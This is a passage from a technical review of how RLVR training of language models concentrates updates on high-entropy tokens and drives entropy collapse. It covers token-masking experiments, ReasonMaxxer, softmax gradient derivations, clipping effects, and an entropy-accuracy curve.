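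Side effects can also do harm. In full training, if an update makes a correctly copied digit less likely, later updates at that digit can push its probability back up. Under the mask, no update corrects the digit directly until its position becomes uncertain enough to pass the cutoff. Liu and colleagues object to masking for a related reason, which is that updates to the tokens of a sequence are coupled. They report that masking lowered performance in their ablation. Their method keeps every token in the loss but uses tighter clipping and a stronger KL penalty where entropy is low, which restrains the confident predictions in a way that masking alone does not.

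### Random tokens as a control

The equal scores at 8 billion parameters would say a lot about uncertain tokens if other subsets of the same size did badly. Random subsets do nearly as well. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, kept each token with a probability of one half and doubled the weight of those they kept. On average this gives the same update as full training, with more noise, and on Qwen3-8B it matched full GRPO. (They also cut answers off at a random point and reweighted what remained, which reduced training time by 29%, not counting the time to generate answers.)

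In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on a random 20% of tokens. The model averaged 33.7% over four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 34.4% for both full training and training on the most uncertain 20%. The random sample would have contained only about a fifth of those most uncertain tokens, or 4% of all tokens. Token updates are evidently so redundant that a model of this size can learn from a small sample of them, so matching full training with a chosen 20% is weak evidence that those tokens are special.

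The failure of the confident tokens is much stronger evidence. Training on a random 20% of tokens nearly matches full training, while training on the most confident 80% falls far short, so the number of tokens can't explain the failure. Li and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained on the most confident 20%: accuracy stayed close to the floor on most measures, and the answers became extremely short. Most of what the model can learn from must therefore involve tokens outside the confident group, though confident tokens may still help when the others are included.

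### Replications and rival rules

| Study | Base model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Another rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.4% | 33.7% (random 20%) |
| Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?* | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1% | 29.9% | 31.2% (relative surprisal) |
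| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5% | 17.9% | 21.8% (relative surprisal) |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.2% | 11.6% | 14.3% (relative surprisal) |

Each study averages scores over its own set of problems, so only scores within a row are comparable. The two later studies confirm the rough equality at 7 to 8 billion parameters and find small losses in smaller models. Neither tested the top-20% rule on a model of 14 billion parameters or more, so the only evidence for the most striking result, the gains Wang and colleagues found at that size, comes from their own runs.

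Equal averages can also hide different results on individual benchmarks. In Li and colleagues' runs, the top-20% rule raised accuracy on MATH from 71.8% to 74.4% but lowered it on AIME from 5.8% to 1.8%. Wang and colleagues found no such loss on AIME with the same base model. But their fully trained model scored 33.3% on AIME 2024, so the two studies compare models with very different accuracy. Li and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens and required an exact match with the reference answer, which may explain some of the gap.

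*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also reports that training can collapse when tokens are selected by attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text when it produces a token. Attention entropy is only weakly correlated with token entropy (−0.19). Training on the 20% of tokens with the highest attention entropy collapsed in five of eight runs. The other three averaged 12.3% on AIME, about twice the score of full training, but that average overstates the method's performance because it excludes the collapsed runs. Keeping all tokens and gradually shifting weight from low to high attention entropy worked better, raising the four-set average from 34.4% to as much as 37.4%.

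Lv and colleagues select tokens by how surprising the sampled token was, given how uncertain the model was at that position. Their relative surprisal index is

$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\log p_t(o_t)}{H_t}$$

The index is zero when the token was as surprising as an average draw, positive when it was less surprising and negative when it was more surprising. If the model chooses among four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the most likely token has an index of 0.28 and the least likely −0.80. If it chooses between two with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the likely one has an index of 0.82 and the unlikely one −81.

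For their smallest model, Lv and colleagues kept tokens with an index between −6 and 0.95. This range includes the four uncertain choices and the likely token at the confident position, which a top-20% entropy cutoff would drop, but excludes the unlikely token at that position. At all three model sizes, the rule beat the entropy rule, and it beat training on all tokens by 2.1 to 3.3 points.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Each model size used its own upper limit, chosen as the best of three on the same benchmarks that the table reports. With the worst of the three, the gain over full training shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.8 points, and the 7-billion-parameter model falls behind the entropy rule. All runs used a single random seed. Even so, the smaller models did best with limits that let in more of the predictable tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that confident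 positions are useless for learning.

Researchers have begun to apply the same idea outside mathematics. *EARL* (2025), for example, focuses updates on high-entropy tokens in Verilog, a language for describing circuits.

### ReasonMaxxer

If the useful signal is concentrated at a few uncertain positions, a much smaller training procedure might be enough. Akgül and colleagues built one, called ReasonMaxxer, which works as follows:

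1. The base model writes 20 answers to each of 150 mathematics problems. The program keeps 50 problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others, which leaves 1,000 answers.
2. The program computes the base model's entropy at every token and marks the positions above a threshold. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the best threshold marked about 5% of tokens.
3. Each answer gets a normalized advantage, as in GRPO. At marked positions, training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely.
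4. At every other position, a KL penalty holds the model's predictions close to the base model's.
5. Training changes only a small LoRA adapter and passes over the answers once.

With $D$ for the marked positions, $\bar{D}$ for the rest and $A$ for the advantage of the answer that contains the token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D} A \log \pi_\theta(o_t) + \frac{0.2}{|\bar{D}|}\sum_{t \in \bar{D}} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \parallel \pi_\theta)$$

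The penalty actively discourages changes to confident predictions, though it doesn't rule them out. This makes it a better test than masking of whether those predictions need to change.

Akgül and colleagues compared ReasonMaxxer with publicly available RL models on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy for five of their eight base models, with the best RL model for each.

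| Base model | Before training | Best RL model | ReasonMaxxer | Cost of RL model | Cost of ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% | 28.2% | $200 | $4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 48.5% | 47.2% | $6,300 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9% | 46.1% | 46.3% | $600 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 43.6% | 44.0% | $103,000 | $25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 40.6% | 47.6% | $4,600 | $4 |

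ReasonMaxxer's costs were measured directly, but some of the other costs are estimates. Akgül and colleagues inferred the $103,000 figure, for example, from published training scripts. Even if that figure is several times too high, the difference is still very large.

The RL models in this comparison are weak, or the evaluation understated their ability. SimpleRL's 32-billion-parameter model scores 6.7% on AIME 2024 here, and ReasonMaxxer scores 11.7%. In *Sparse but Critical*, the same SimpleRL model scores 25.5%, and the DAPO model trained from the same base scores 44.8%. The base model also does worse here (1.7% against 8.2%), so the test conditions must explain part of the gap. Akgül and colleagues gave all models in a family the same prompt, which may differ from the one each RL model was trained with.

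The Qwen3-4B row is stranger, because the RL model solves 49% of a set of olympiad problems but only 5% of the problems from AMC 2023, a competition for school students. The base model solves 22% of the AMC problems. The RL model also scores below the base model on AIME. Without AMC and AIME, the RL model averages 59.2% and ReasonMaxxer 57.2%, which reverses their ranking.

ReasonMaxxer still learns from rewards on the model's own attempts, although Akgül and colleagues call it free of reinforcement learning. The first term of its loss has the same gradient as the basic policy-gradient update at the start of training, restricted to the marked positions. The method also needs the failed attempts. When Akgül and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on correct answers alone, its MATH-500 score rose from 29.8% to 39.8%, compared with 50.2% for the full method. ReasonMaxxer leaves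 out the loop in which the improved model writes new answers and learns from them. The results suggest that one round of learning can bring a model to about the level of these particular RL models, but they don't show that it could replace a long DAPO run.

They also don't show that the method works because of the marked positions. The ablations vary the threshold and remove the wrong answers, but they don't apply the same loss at randomly chosen positions. That comparison matters because training on random tokens does well in ordinary RLVR.

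### Learning signal and changed predictions

The tokens a model learns from need not be the ones whose predictions end up different. *Sparse but Critical* tried to connect the two by giving tokens different weights according to how much their predictions were changing. Training multiplied each token's advantage by

$$w_t = 1 + s\left(\sigma(\alpha\,\text{KL}_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

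where $\text{KL}_t$ estimates how far the prediction had moved since the model wrote the current batch of answers, not since the base model. The constant $s$ sets how far the weights can depart from 1. A positive $\alpha$ favors tokens whose predictions are moving, and a negative one favors tokens whose predictions are still.

Both versions beat ordinary DAPO. Over three runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO averaged 42.48% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems, compared with 45.05% with more weight on moving tokens and 44.92% with more weight on still ones. The Qwen Pilot Team takes this as support for the idea that a targeted minority of tokens drives the improvement. But opposite weightings produced nearly the same gain, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer moving tokens. Perhaps any mild variation in the weights helps, or the baseline runs scored low by chance (their average had a spread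 of 1.35 points). Random weights of the same size would have been a useful control.

Position in the answer shows more clearly that the tokens RL changes most are not always the most useful to train on. *Sparse but Critical* compared finished RL models with their base model and found that their predictions differed most, on average, at the start of an answer. But when Li and colleagues trained a model on only the first 20% of each answer, rewards stayed low, answers became very short and accuracy remained near zero. Training on the last 20% worked better, though still worse than training on the whole answer. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) likewise concludes that later positions matter more for learning.

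One likely reason is that fewer random choices follow a late token, so the reward better reflects that token's effect. The openings-only run may also have failed because its loss did not correct the rest of the answer, including the format of the result. Under either explanation, predictions at the start of an answer can change a lot during full training partly because of what the model learns from later tokens.

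At all three model sizes, Lv and colleagues' rule selects more of the positions with a high JS divergence between the base and RL models than selection by entropy does. How meaningful this is depends on how many tokens each rule selects, because a rule that keeps more tokens will tend to include more of these positions.

In these experiments, models could improve without direct updates from their confident tokens, and they improved little when trained on those tokens alone. To test whether the confident predictions themselves have to change, one could train a model on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and measure how far it diverges from the base model at the positions the mask excluded. One could then reset those predictions to the base model's during generation and check whether accuracy falls, which would show whether any changes there matter.

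## Theory: why updates fall on uncertain tokens and why entropy drops

In experiments, RLVR changes a model's predictions mostly where the model was undecided, and entropy falls during training unless something prevents it. Both effects follow largely from how the softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities. The derivations below treat the scores at each position as separate numbers that training can adjust freely, although in a real model the same weights produce all of them.

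### How hard each token pushes

For each token in an answer, an update follows the gradient of the token's log-probability, multiplied by the answer's advantage. Under the softmax, the log-probability of token $k$ is

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Adding a small amount to the token's own score $z_k$ adds the same amount to the first term. Adding it to any score $z_j$ adds $p_j$ times that amount to the second term, which has a minus sign. So

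$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_j} = \mathbb{1}[j = k] - p_j$$

Written as a vector, this is $e_k - p$, where $e_k$ has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other, and $p$ is the next-token distribution. If the answer was correct, the sampled token's score rises in proportion to $1 - p_k$, and every other score falls in proportion to that token's own probability. If the answer was wrong, the signs reverse.

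With only two candidate tokens, the components are $1-p$ and $-(1-p)$, so the vector's length is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, or about $1.41\,(1-p)$. The length is 0.014 for a token with a probability of 0.99, and 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.3. A token that the model was almost certain to write therefore barely changes the scores, whatever the reward.

The exception is a rare token at a confident position. If the sampler draws the token with a probability of 0.01 instead of the one with 0.99, the length is 1.40, which is 99 times the length for the likelier token. The draw is also 99 times as rare, so over many samples the two tokens contribute equally to the total push at that position.

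*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* uses this gradient to explain why RLVR changes so few predictions. The absolute values of the components of $e_k - p$ add up to $2(1-p_k)$, which grows as $p_k$ falls. In one step of a DAPO run, low-probability tokens accounted for most of the total gradient, though the model seldom sampled them. The Qwen team then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from a sampler that left out the unlikely tail of each distribution. Even a mild filter, a top-p of 0.95, lowered performance substantially, and stricter filters lowered it further. At the earlier position where "Wait" had a probability of 0.02 and the leading token 0.97, this mild filter keeps only the leading token, so training could never reward a "Wait" there. But it also removes unlikely tokens at uncertain positions, so the experiment doesn't show at which kind of position the model needed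 them.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* points out that $1-p_k$, averaged over the model's own draws, equals $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$. This is the quantity $C$ from the analysis of forks, the chance that two draws differ. In the example from that analysis, the opening word therefore gets about 35 times as much push per visit as the copied digit. Updates thus concentrate on uncertain positions on average, although a single large push can occur at any position.

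### From pushes to changed predictions

A large push doesn't guarantee a lasting change, because pushes at the same position can cancel. Let $A_j$ be the advantage of token $j$ itself, meaning how much better the model does on average after writing that token than it does at that position overall. The average push on its score is then

$$\sum_k p_k A_k\,(\mathbb{1}[k=j] - p_j) = p_j A_j$$

The second part drops out because the advantages, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, average to zero. If four synonyms lead to a correct answer equally often, every $A_j$ is zero. Individual samples still produce large updates in both directions, but these cancel on average, leaving only noise. This helps explain why most uncertain positions keep their predictions. In the comparison before and after training, the first choice changed at no more than 4.1% of positions. Even if all of these were among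 the most uncertain 20%, about four fifths of that group would have kept the same first choice.

The softmax also limits how far a given push can move a probability. With two tokens, a small change in the scores changes the first token's probability by

$$\delta p \approx p(1-p)\,(\delta z_1 - \delta z_2)$$

and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even split but only 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The table shows one update at a two-token position after a correct answer, with a step size times advantage of 0.1. (The step is unrealistically large, to make the changes visible.)

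| Probability of the sampled token | Length of the gradient | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.99002 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.525 |
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.330 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.0122 |

The rare token gets the strongest push, but its probability rises by only about 0.002. That is a relative increase of 22%, which puts the probability ratio above the usual clipping limit of 1.2. A token with probability 0.01 needs many such updates to become the most likely, and the model has to keep sampling it. At an uncertain position, the most likely token can change much sooner.

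### What the outcome reveals about a token

A token's entropy also limits how much any training method could learn at that position from the final result. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* derives this limit with a thought experiment. Suppose an observer knows the text up to some position and the model's next-token distribution there, but not which token the model wrote. Later the observer learns whether the final answer was correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model had written token $k$ is now

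$$h_k = p_k \frac{Q_k}{V}$$

after a correct answer, where $Q_k$ is the chance of success after token $k$ and $V$ the overall chance. After a wrong answer, $1-Q_k$ and $1-V$ take their places. An ideal update would make the model favor tokens that success makes more likely in hindsight. The average KL divergence between the revised distribution and the original one equals the mutual information between token and outcome, and

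$$I(\text{token};\text{outcome}) = H - H(\text{token} \mid \text{outcome}) \le H$$

The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the outcome is known, and it can't be negative. The bound is exact only when the context and the outcome together determine the token.

In the earlier example, the model copies the right digit with probability 0.99 and then succeeds 90% of the time. If it copies the wrong digit, it always fails. After a correct answer, the observer knows that the digit was right. After a wrong answer, the probability that the digit was wrong rises from 1% to 9%. The average shift is 0.023 nats, below the position's entropy of 0.056 nats. For the interchangeable opening words in the same example, the shift is zero even though the entropy is much higher.

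The limit applies only to the average, so a single result can still cause a large revision at a position where the model is very confident. Here, a failure makes the wrong digit nine times as likely as before. The limit also can't exceed 0.69 nats, the most information a right-or-wrong result can carry, so entropy above that level doesn't raise it.

To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on high-entropy tokens (those above the average) and low-entropy tokens, from either correct or wrong answers. With correct answers, training on low-entropy tokens took about 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy ones to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024, although only about a quarter of all tokens were high-entropy. With wrong answers, training on high-entropy tokens was about 1.5 times as fast as training on low-entropy ones. The softmax gradient alone would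 produce the same order, because it is smaller for tokens the model is confident about, so the experiment can't establish that the limit on information slows training.

### Entropy change as a covariance

The second fact, falling entropy, needs one more derivation. For any number of tokens, a small change $\delta z$ in the scores changes the probabilities by

$$\delta p_j \approx p_j\,(\delta z_j - \overline{\delta z}), \qquad \overline{\delta z} = \sum_i p_i\,\delta z_i$$

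A token gains probability if its score rises by more than the average. Entropy is $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, so its change is $-\sum_j \delta p_j (\log p_j + 1)$. The 1 drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero. Substituting the first formula gives

$$\delta H \approx -\sum_j p_j\,(\delta z_j - \overline{\delta z})\log p_j = -\text{Cov}_{p}(\log p,\ \delta z)$$

The covariance is positive when tokens with above-average log-probability also get above-average increases in their scores. Entropy then falls because the likely tokens become even more likely. Cui and colleagues adapted this result from a 2025 article by Jiacai Liu and worked out what it implies for two kinds of training.

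With the ordinary policy gradient and a step size $\eta$, the average change in a token's score is $\eta\,p_j A_j$, as derived above, so

$$\delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{p}(\log p,\ p A)$$

The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, not by how much the parameters change. This removes the factor $p_j$:

$$\delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{p}(\log p,\ A)$$

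The natural gradient takes so much computation that few people train language models with it, but PPO's limit on probability changes serves a similar purpose.

Suppose a position has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and advantages +0.25 and −1. The average advantage is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0, so the covariance is just the average product of log-probability and advantage:

$$0.8 \times (-0.223) \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times (-1.609) \times (-1) \approx 0.28$$

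Under the natural gradient, entropy falls by about 0.28 times the step size. If the advantages are −0.25 and +1, it rises by the same amount. The ordinary policy gradient changes entropy in the same directions but by less, about 0.09 times the step size.

### Why the likely token usually wins

Entropy therefore falls when the more probable tokens are also the better ones. Cui and colleagues argue that this is usually the case because base models are well calibrated, meaning they tend to be right when they are confident. A model that solves a problem on most attempts must be writing mostly good tokens, so training rewards tokens that were already probable. On hard problems, confidence is a less reliable guide to success. As this explanation predicts, Cui and colleagues found higher covariance for prompts that the model usually solved and lower covariance for those it usually failed.

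They measured the covariance over whole answers, however, using the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. An answer can score high on that measure because its routine tokens are predictable, so the result doesn't show that the model is calibrated at each decision. (Over a training run, the measured covariance stayed positive and followed the fall in entropy, and the methods Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrain the tokens that contribute most to it.)

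Entropy also eventually falls when the better token starts out unlikely. As training raises that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.69 nats. Beyond 0.5, entropy falls again, approaching zero as the token becomes certain. Wherever one token is even slightly better than the others, training that only maximizes reward eventually favors choosing it every time.

### One sampled token at a time

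The covariance averages over every token the model might draw. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead calculate the effect of a single sampled token $k$. With $S_j = p_j(H + \log p_j)$, the change is

$$\delta H \approx -\alpha\Big(S_k - \sum_j p_j S_j\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size times the advantage and the probability ratio. If an update changed only the sampled token's score, rewarding the token would lower entropy whenever its probability exceeded $e^{-H}$. A real update also lowers the other scores, which the subtracted average takes into account.

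For the four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, $e^{-H}$ is 0.28. Rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy by $0.10\alpha$, and rewarding the other three raises it by $0.02\alpha$, $0.11\alpha$ and $0.14\alpha$. The second token raises entropy even though its probability is above 0.28, because of the subtracted average. Weighted by how often the model draws each token, the four effects cancel exactly. This holds for any distribution, provided the model samples from its own current probabilities. Rewarding tokens at random would therefore leave entropy unchanged on average, and entropy falls only if the advantages are related to the probabilities.

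Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, split the same formula into two terms. They argue that lowering entropy is easier than raising it, because the sampler mostly draws high-probability tokens, and rewarding those sharpens the distribution. The frequency of these draws can't fully explain the asymmetry, since the updates that raise entropy are rarer but larger, and make up the difference on average. But it helps explain why a collapsed model recovers slowly, because the large increases depend on tokens that the model now hardly ever writes, and a batch may contain none of them. Zhang and colleagues also found that a small share of updates accounted for much of the total effect on entropy.

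In the earlier two-token example, penalties lower entropy more than rewards do. Under the ordinary policy gradient, entropy falls by 0.089, of which 0.018 comes from rewarding the likely token and 0.071 from penalizing the unlikely one. The model writes the unlikely token only a fifth of the time, but each penalty moves the scores much further than each reward does.

The balance depends on the sampling temperature. In the four-token example, a temperature of 2 gives the unlikely tokens a larger share of the draws, so rewarding every draw equally would raise entropy by 0.02 times the step size. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *SCOPE-RL* that if training on correct answers alone lowers entropy at temperature 1, sampling at a slightly higher temperature makes the fall smaller. In their experiments, raising the temperature for all answers didn't stop entropy from falling, because wrong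 answers sampled at high temperature had the opposite effect.

### What clipping does to entropy

PPO and GRPO clip both increases and decreases in a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limit on decreases raises entropy and the limit on increases lowers it.

Clipping usually limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.95 can't reach the upper limit, because its probability can rise by at most about 5%, and it rarely falls by a fifth within one batch. Clipping therefore acts almost only on unlikely tokens. Compared with no clipping, entropy ends up lower when clipping stops an unlikely token from rising, because the rise would have spread the distribution, and higher when clipping stops one from falling,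 because this keeps an alternative available.

This is consistent with the finding that clip-higher, DAPO's change to the upper limit, raises entropy. In Park and colleagues' title, "clip-high" means clipping an increase, while "clip-higher" means raising the upper limit. A higher upper limit clips fewer increases and so reduces the downward pressure on entropy. Cui and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the covariance. The tokens that clip-higher restores to the update have low probabilities and positive advantages, with an average covariance of about −0.03, so training on them raises entropy. By the same reasoning, a tighter lower limit should also raise entropy, because it clips more decreases.

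The argument depends on one token being dominant. In a Qwen2.5-3B model, Park and colleagues found a token with a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. With a threshold of 0.99, the shares were 63% and 86%. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, their proof requires the leading token to have a probability of about 0.987 or more, so it doesn't cover the uncertain positions where most of the learning takes place. At those positions, clipping can have the opposite effect on entropy. If the leading token has a probability of 0.4, it can reach its ceiling at 0.48, and clipping it then prevents a fall in entropy. In a model with random initial weights, whose predictions are close to uniform, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy.

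Random rewards separate the effect of clipping from that of learning. If advantages are unrelated to the answers, the covariance term vanishes and only clipping can move entropy in a consistent direction. With the floor at 0.8 and the ceiling at 1.2, entropy fell under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, so the ceiling had more effect than the floor. Part of the reason may be that equal changes in a token's score reach the ceiling first. For a rare token, increasing the score by 0.18 raises the probability by 20%, but lowering the probability by 20% requires a decrease of 0.22. When Park and colleagues removed the ceiling and kept the floor, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real ones. Clipping therefore contributes to entropy collapse, but real rewards can lower entropy even without the ceiling.

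### What the derivations leave out

These results assume that each context has its own scores, that steps are small and that training follows the plain gradient. Language models most obviously violate the first assumption, because their contexts share weights. In Cui and colleagues' runs, each round of sampling produced eight answers to each of 512 problems. If an answer has 1,000 tokens, each token is one of about four million that change the shared weights. The other tokens' updates can outweigh its own and may point in a different direction.

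The formula $\delta H \approx -\text{Cov}(\log p, \delta z)$ holds for any small change in the scores, including changes that come through shared weights. Shared weights do break the next step, which replaces the change in a token's score with that token's advantage. They do less damage to the explanation for why confident predictions barely move, because the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the effect of every score change at a confident position, including changes caused by other parts of the batch. Many small changes in the same direction can still add up.

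A small learning rate does not by itself make higher-order terms negligible. Wang and colleagues, in the paper on entropy dynamics, argue that it does, citing a rate of about $10^{-6}$. But the learning rate limits the change in each weight, and a score depends on billions of weights. Whenever clipping is active, some probabilities have already changed by a fifth within a single batch. The formula is still accurate for moderate steps. In the natural-gradient example, a step size of 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.0279 nats, and the formula predicts 0.0277. The formula is least accurate at an even split between two tokens, where it predicts no change. Raising one score by 1 relative to the other changes that split to 73–27 and lowers entropy by 0.11 nats.

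Most training uses Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient steps. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. If all the gradients shrank to a tenth, the steps would soon return to their former size, so weak gradients at confident positions don't by themselves guarantee small changes in the weights. Adam also carries momentum, so earlier batches continue to affect later updates. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

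Park and colleagues tested the predicted direction of clipping's effect on entropy in a real model with AdamW. They gave Qwen2.5-3B one ordinary update, copied the model and its optimizer state, and ran a second update on each copy with different clipping. They then measured each copy's entropy on the same texts. Clipping increases in token probability lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and clipping decreases in token probability raised it by about 0.0006 nats. The signs were the same whether or not the other limit was active. This supports the predicted signs with shared weights and AdamW, but the test covered only one update of one model.

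Policy entropy is an average over the text the model currently writes, so it can also change when the model starts writing different text. An analysis that keeps the texts fixed misses this effect. If training leads the model to check its work more often, its answers contain more of the uncertain positions where a check might begin, and the average can rise even if no individual prediction has become less certain. Longer stretches of routine calculation would lower the average in the same way.

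## Training runs: how far entropy falls and what happens when it is held up

The theory predicts whether a single update raises or lowers entropy, but how far entropy falls over a whole run has to be measured. In the broadest set of runs, Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus and kept the clipping limit at its usual 0.2. Policy entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then kept declining toward zero. Accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and leveled off.

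Each run lasted 2,400 gradient steps. On average, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the total drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By step 800, a third of the way through, those figures had risen to 94% and 93%.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the policy entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell by 95%, from 0.366 nats before training to 0.018 after a GRPO run with four updates per batch. Answers can still vary at 0.018 nats, because token entropies add up along an answer. An answer of 1,000 tokens has about 18 nats, as much uncertainty as a choice among $e^{18}$, or 66 million, equally likely answers, though many of these would differ only in wording. The same calculation gives $e^{366}$ before training.

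Policy entropy can also fall because the model starts to write more predictable text. Jin and colleagues excluded that effect by measuring entropy on the problem statements, which stay the same during training. Entropy fell there too, and more on AIME problems than on instruction-following tasks unrelated to the training data. So the model's predictions did become more certain, although this measurement doesn't show how much of the fall in entropy on its own answers has the same cause.

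How far entropy fell depended on ordinary training settings. With one update per batch instead of four, it ended at 0.118 nats. When Jin and colleagues used one update per batch but cut the training set from about 17,000 problems to 616, it ended below 0.03. They tried two small sets. The one chosen from clusters of similar problems nevertheless produced a slightly better model than the full set (45.1% against 44.1% on five mathematics benchmarks), while the one chosen at random produced a worse model (41.2%).

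### A curve linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy $R$ and policy entropy $\mathcal{H}$ followed the same kind of curve in each of their runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each model and type of task. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, accuracy at an entropy of 1 nat is 0.7 − 0.2 × 2.72, or about 0.16. It rises to 0.37 at 0.5 nats and 0.50 at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so the curve implies that accuracy can't exceed $b - a$, here 0.50, however long training continues.

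The curve predicts well within a run. Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and extrapolated over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for programming. Three algorithms that compute advantages differently gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, and the coefficients changed smoothly with model size. They conclude that the model trades entropy for reward, but that the relationship may not be universal, since other researchers had seen different entropy patterns with other starting models or with training text from another source.

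A good fit within runs can't establish that trade. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and slowly later, and plotting any two such quantities against each other tends to give a smooth curve. Perhaps lower entropy raises accuracy. Perhaps learning which tokens work does both at once. Accuracy can also lower entropy through the way the average is built. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split it by outcome:

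$$\mathcal{H} = p_{+}\mathcal{H}_{+} + p_{-}\mathcal{H}_{-}$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers, and $\mathcal{H}_+$ and $\mathcal{H}_-$ are their average token entropies. Wrong answers had higher entropy in all 12 models that Yu and colleagues compared. In 10 of them, the difference was also statistically clear on problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Suppose correct answers average 0.3 nats and wrong ones 0.5. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, policy entropy falls from 0.46 to 0.38 even if neither group's entropy changes. This effect could account for part of the early relationship, but not for a collapse to near zero, because the average can't drop below 0.3 unless at least one group becomes more certain.

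The ceiling is predicted for runs that use the same recipe and the same data. If training could improve performance only by using up entropy, a run that kept its entropy high would do worse. Testing this requires changing entropy on purpose. Two methods for doing so, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, use the covariance formula to choose which tokens to restrain, so it matters how well the formula matches real training runs.

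### Does the covariance formula predict the fall?

According to that formula, entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also have higher advantages. Cui and colleagues write in their abstract that the measured covariance and the change in entropy "matched exactly". Their evidence is a pair of curves from one run on Qwen2.5-7B without clipping, in which they treated each whole answer as a single action. Both curves are high early in training and low later. This supports the formula's account of the overall trend, but the curves could share this shape without matching at each step.

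Jin and colleagues repeated five kinds of training run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, recorded the covariance and the change in entropy at each step, and found generally small rank correlations between the two. They suspect the optimizer is responsible, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps while their runs used AdamW.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness, with rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08 in three models. The paper's own formula reached 0.61 to 0.72, yet it also assumes plain gradient steps and separately adjustable scores for each context, so AdamW is unlikely to fully explain the low correlations. The main difference is that the paper's formula compares a token's log-probability with the average at its own position, whereas the batch version of the covariance uses the average over all positions.

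In the four-token example from the theory, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4 and a log-probability of −0.92. The average log-probability at that position is −1.28, so the token is more likely than average there, and rewarding it lowers entropy. But if the batch average is −0.37, the token falls below it, and the batch calculation wrongly predicts that entropy will rise. This error is especially likely at uncertain positions, where most of the learning takes place.

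Hao and colleagues' formula is better but still far from exact, since its Pearson correlation with the measured changes was only about 0.4. Yu and colleagues came much closer by measuring how the scores changed instead of predicting those changes from the advantages. They compared successive checkpoints from 11 runs and computed the covariance over the full vocabulary. The covariance gave the right direction in 42 of 44 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.986 and a typical error of 13%.

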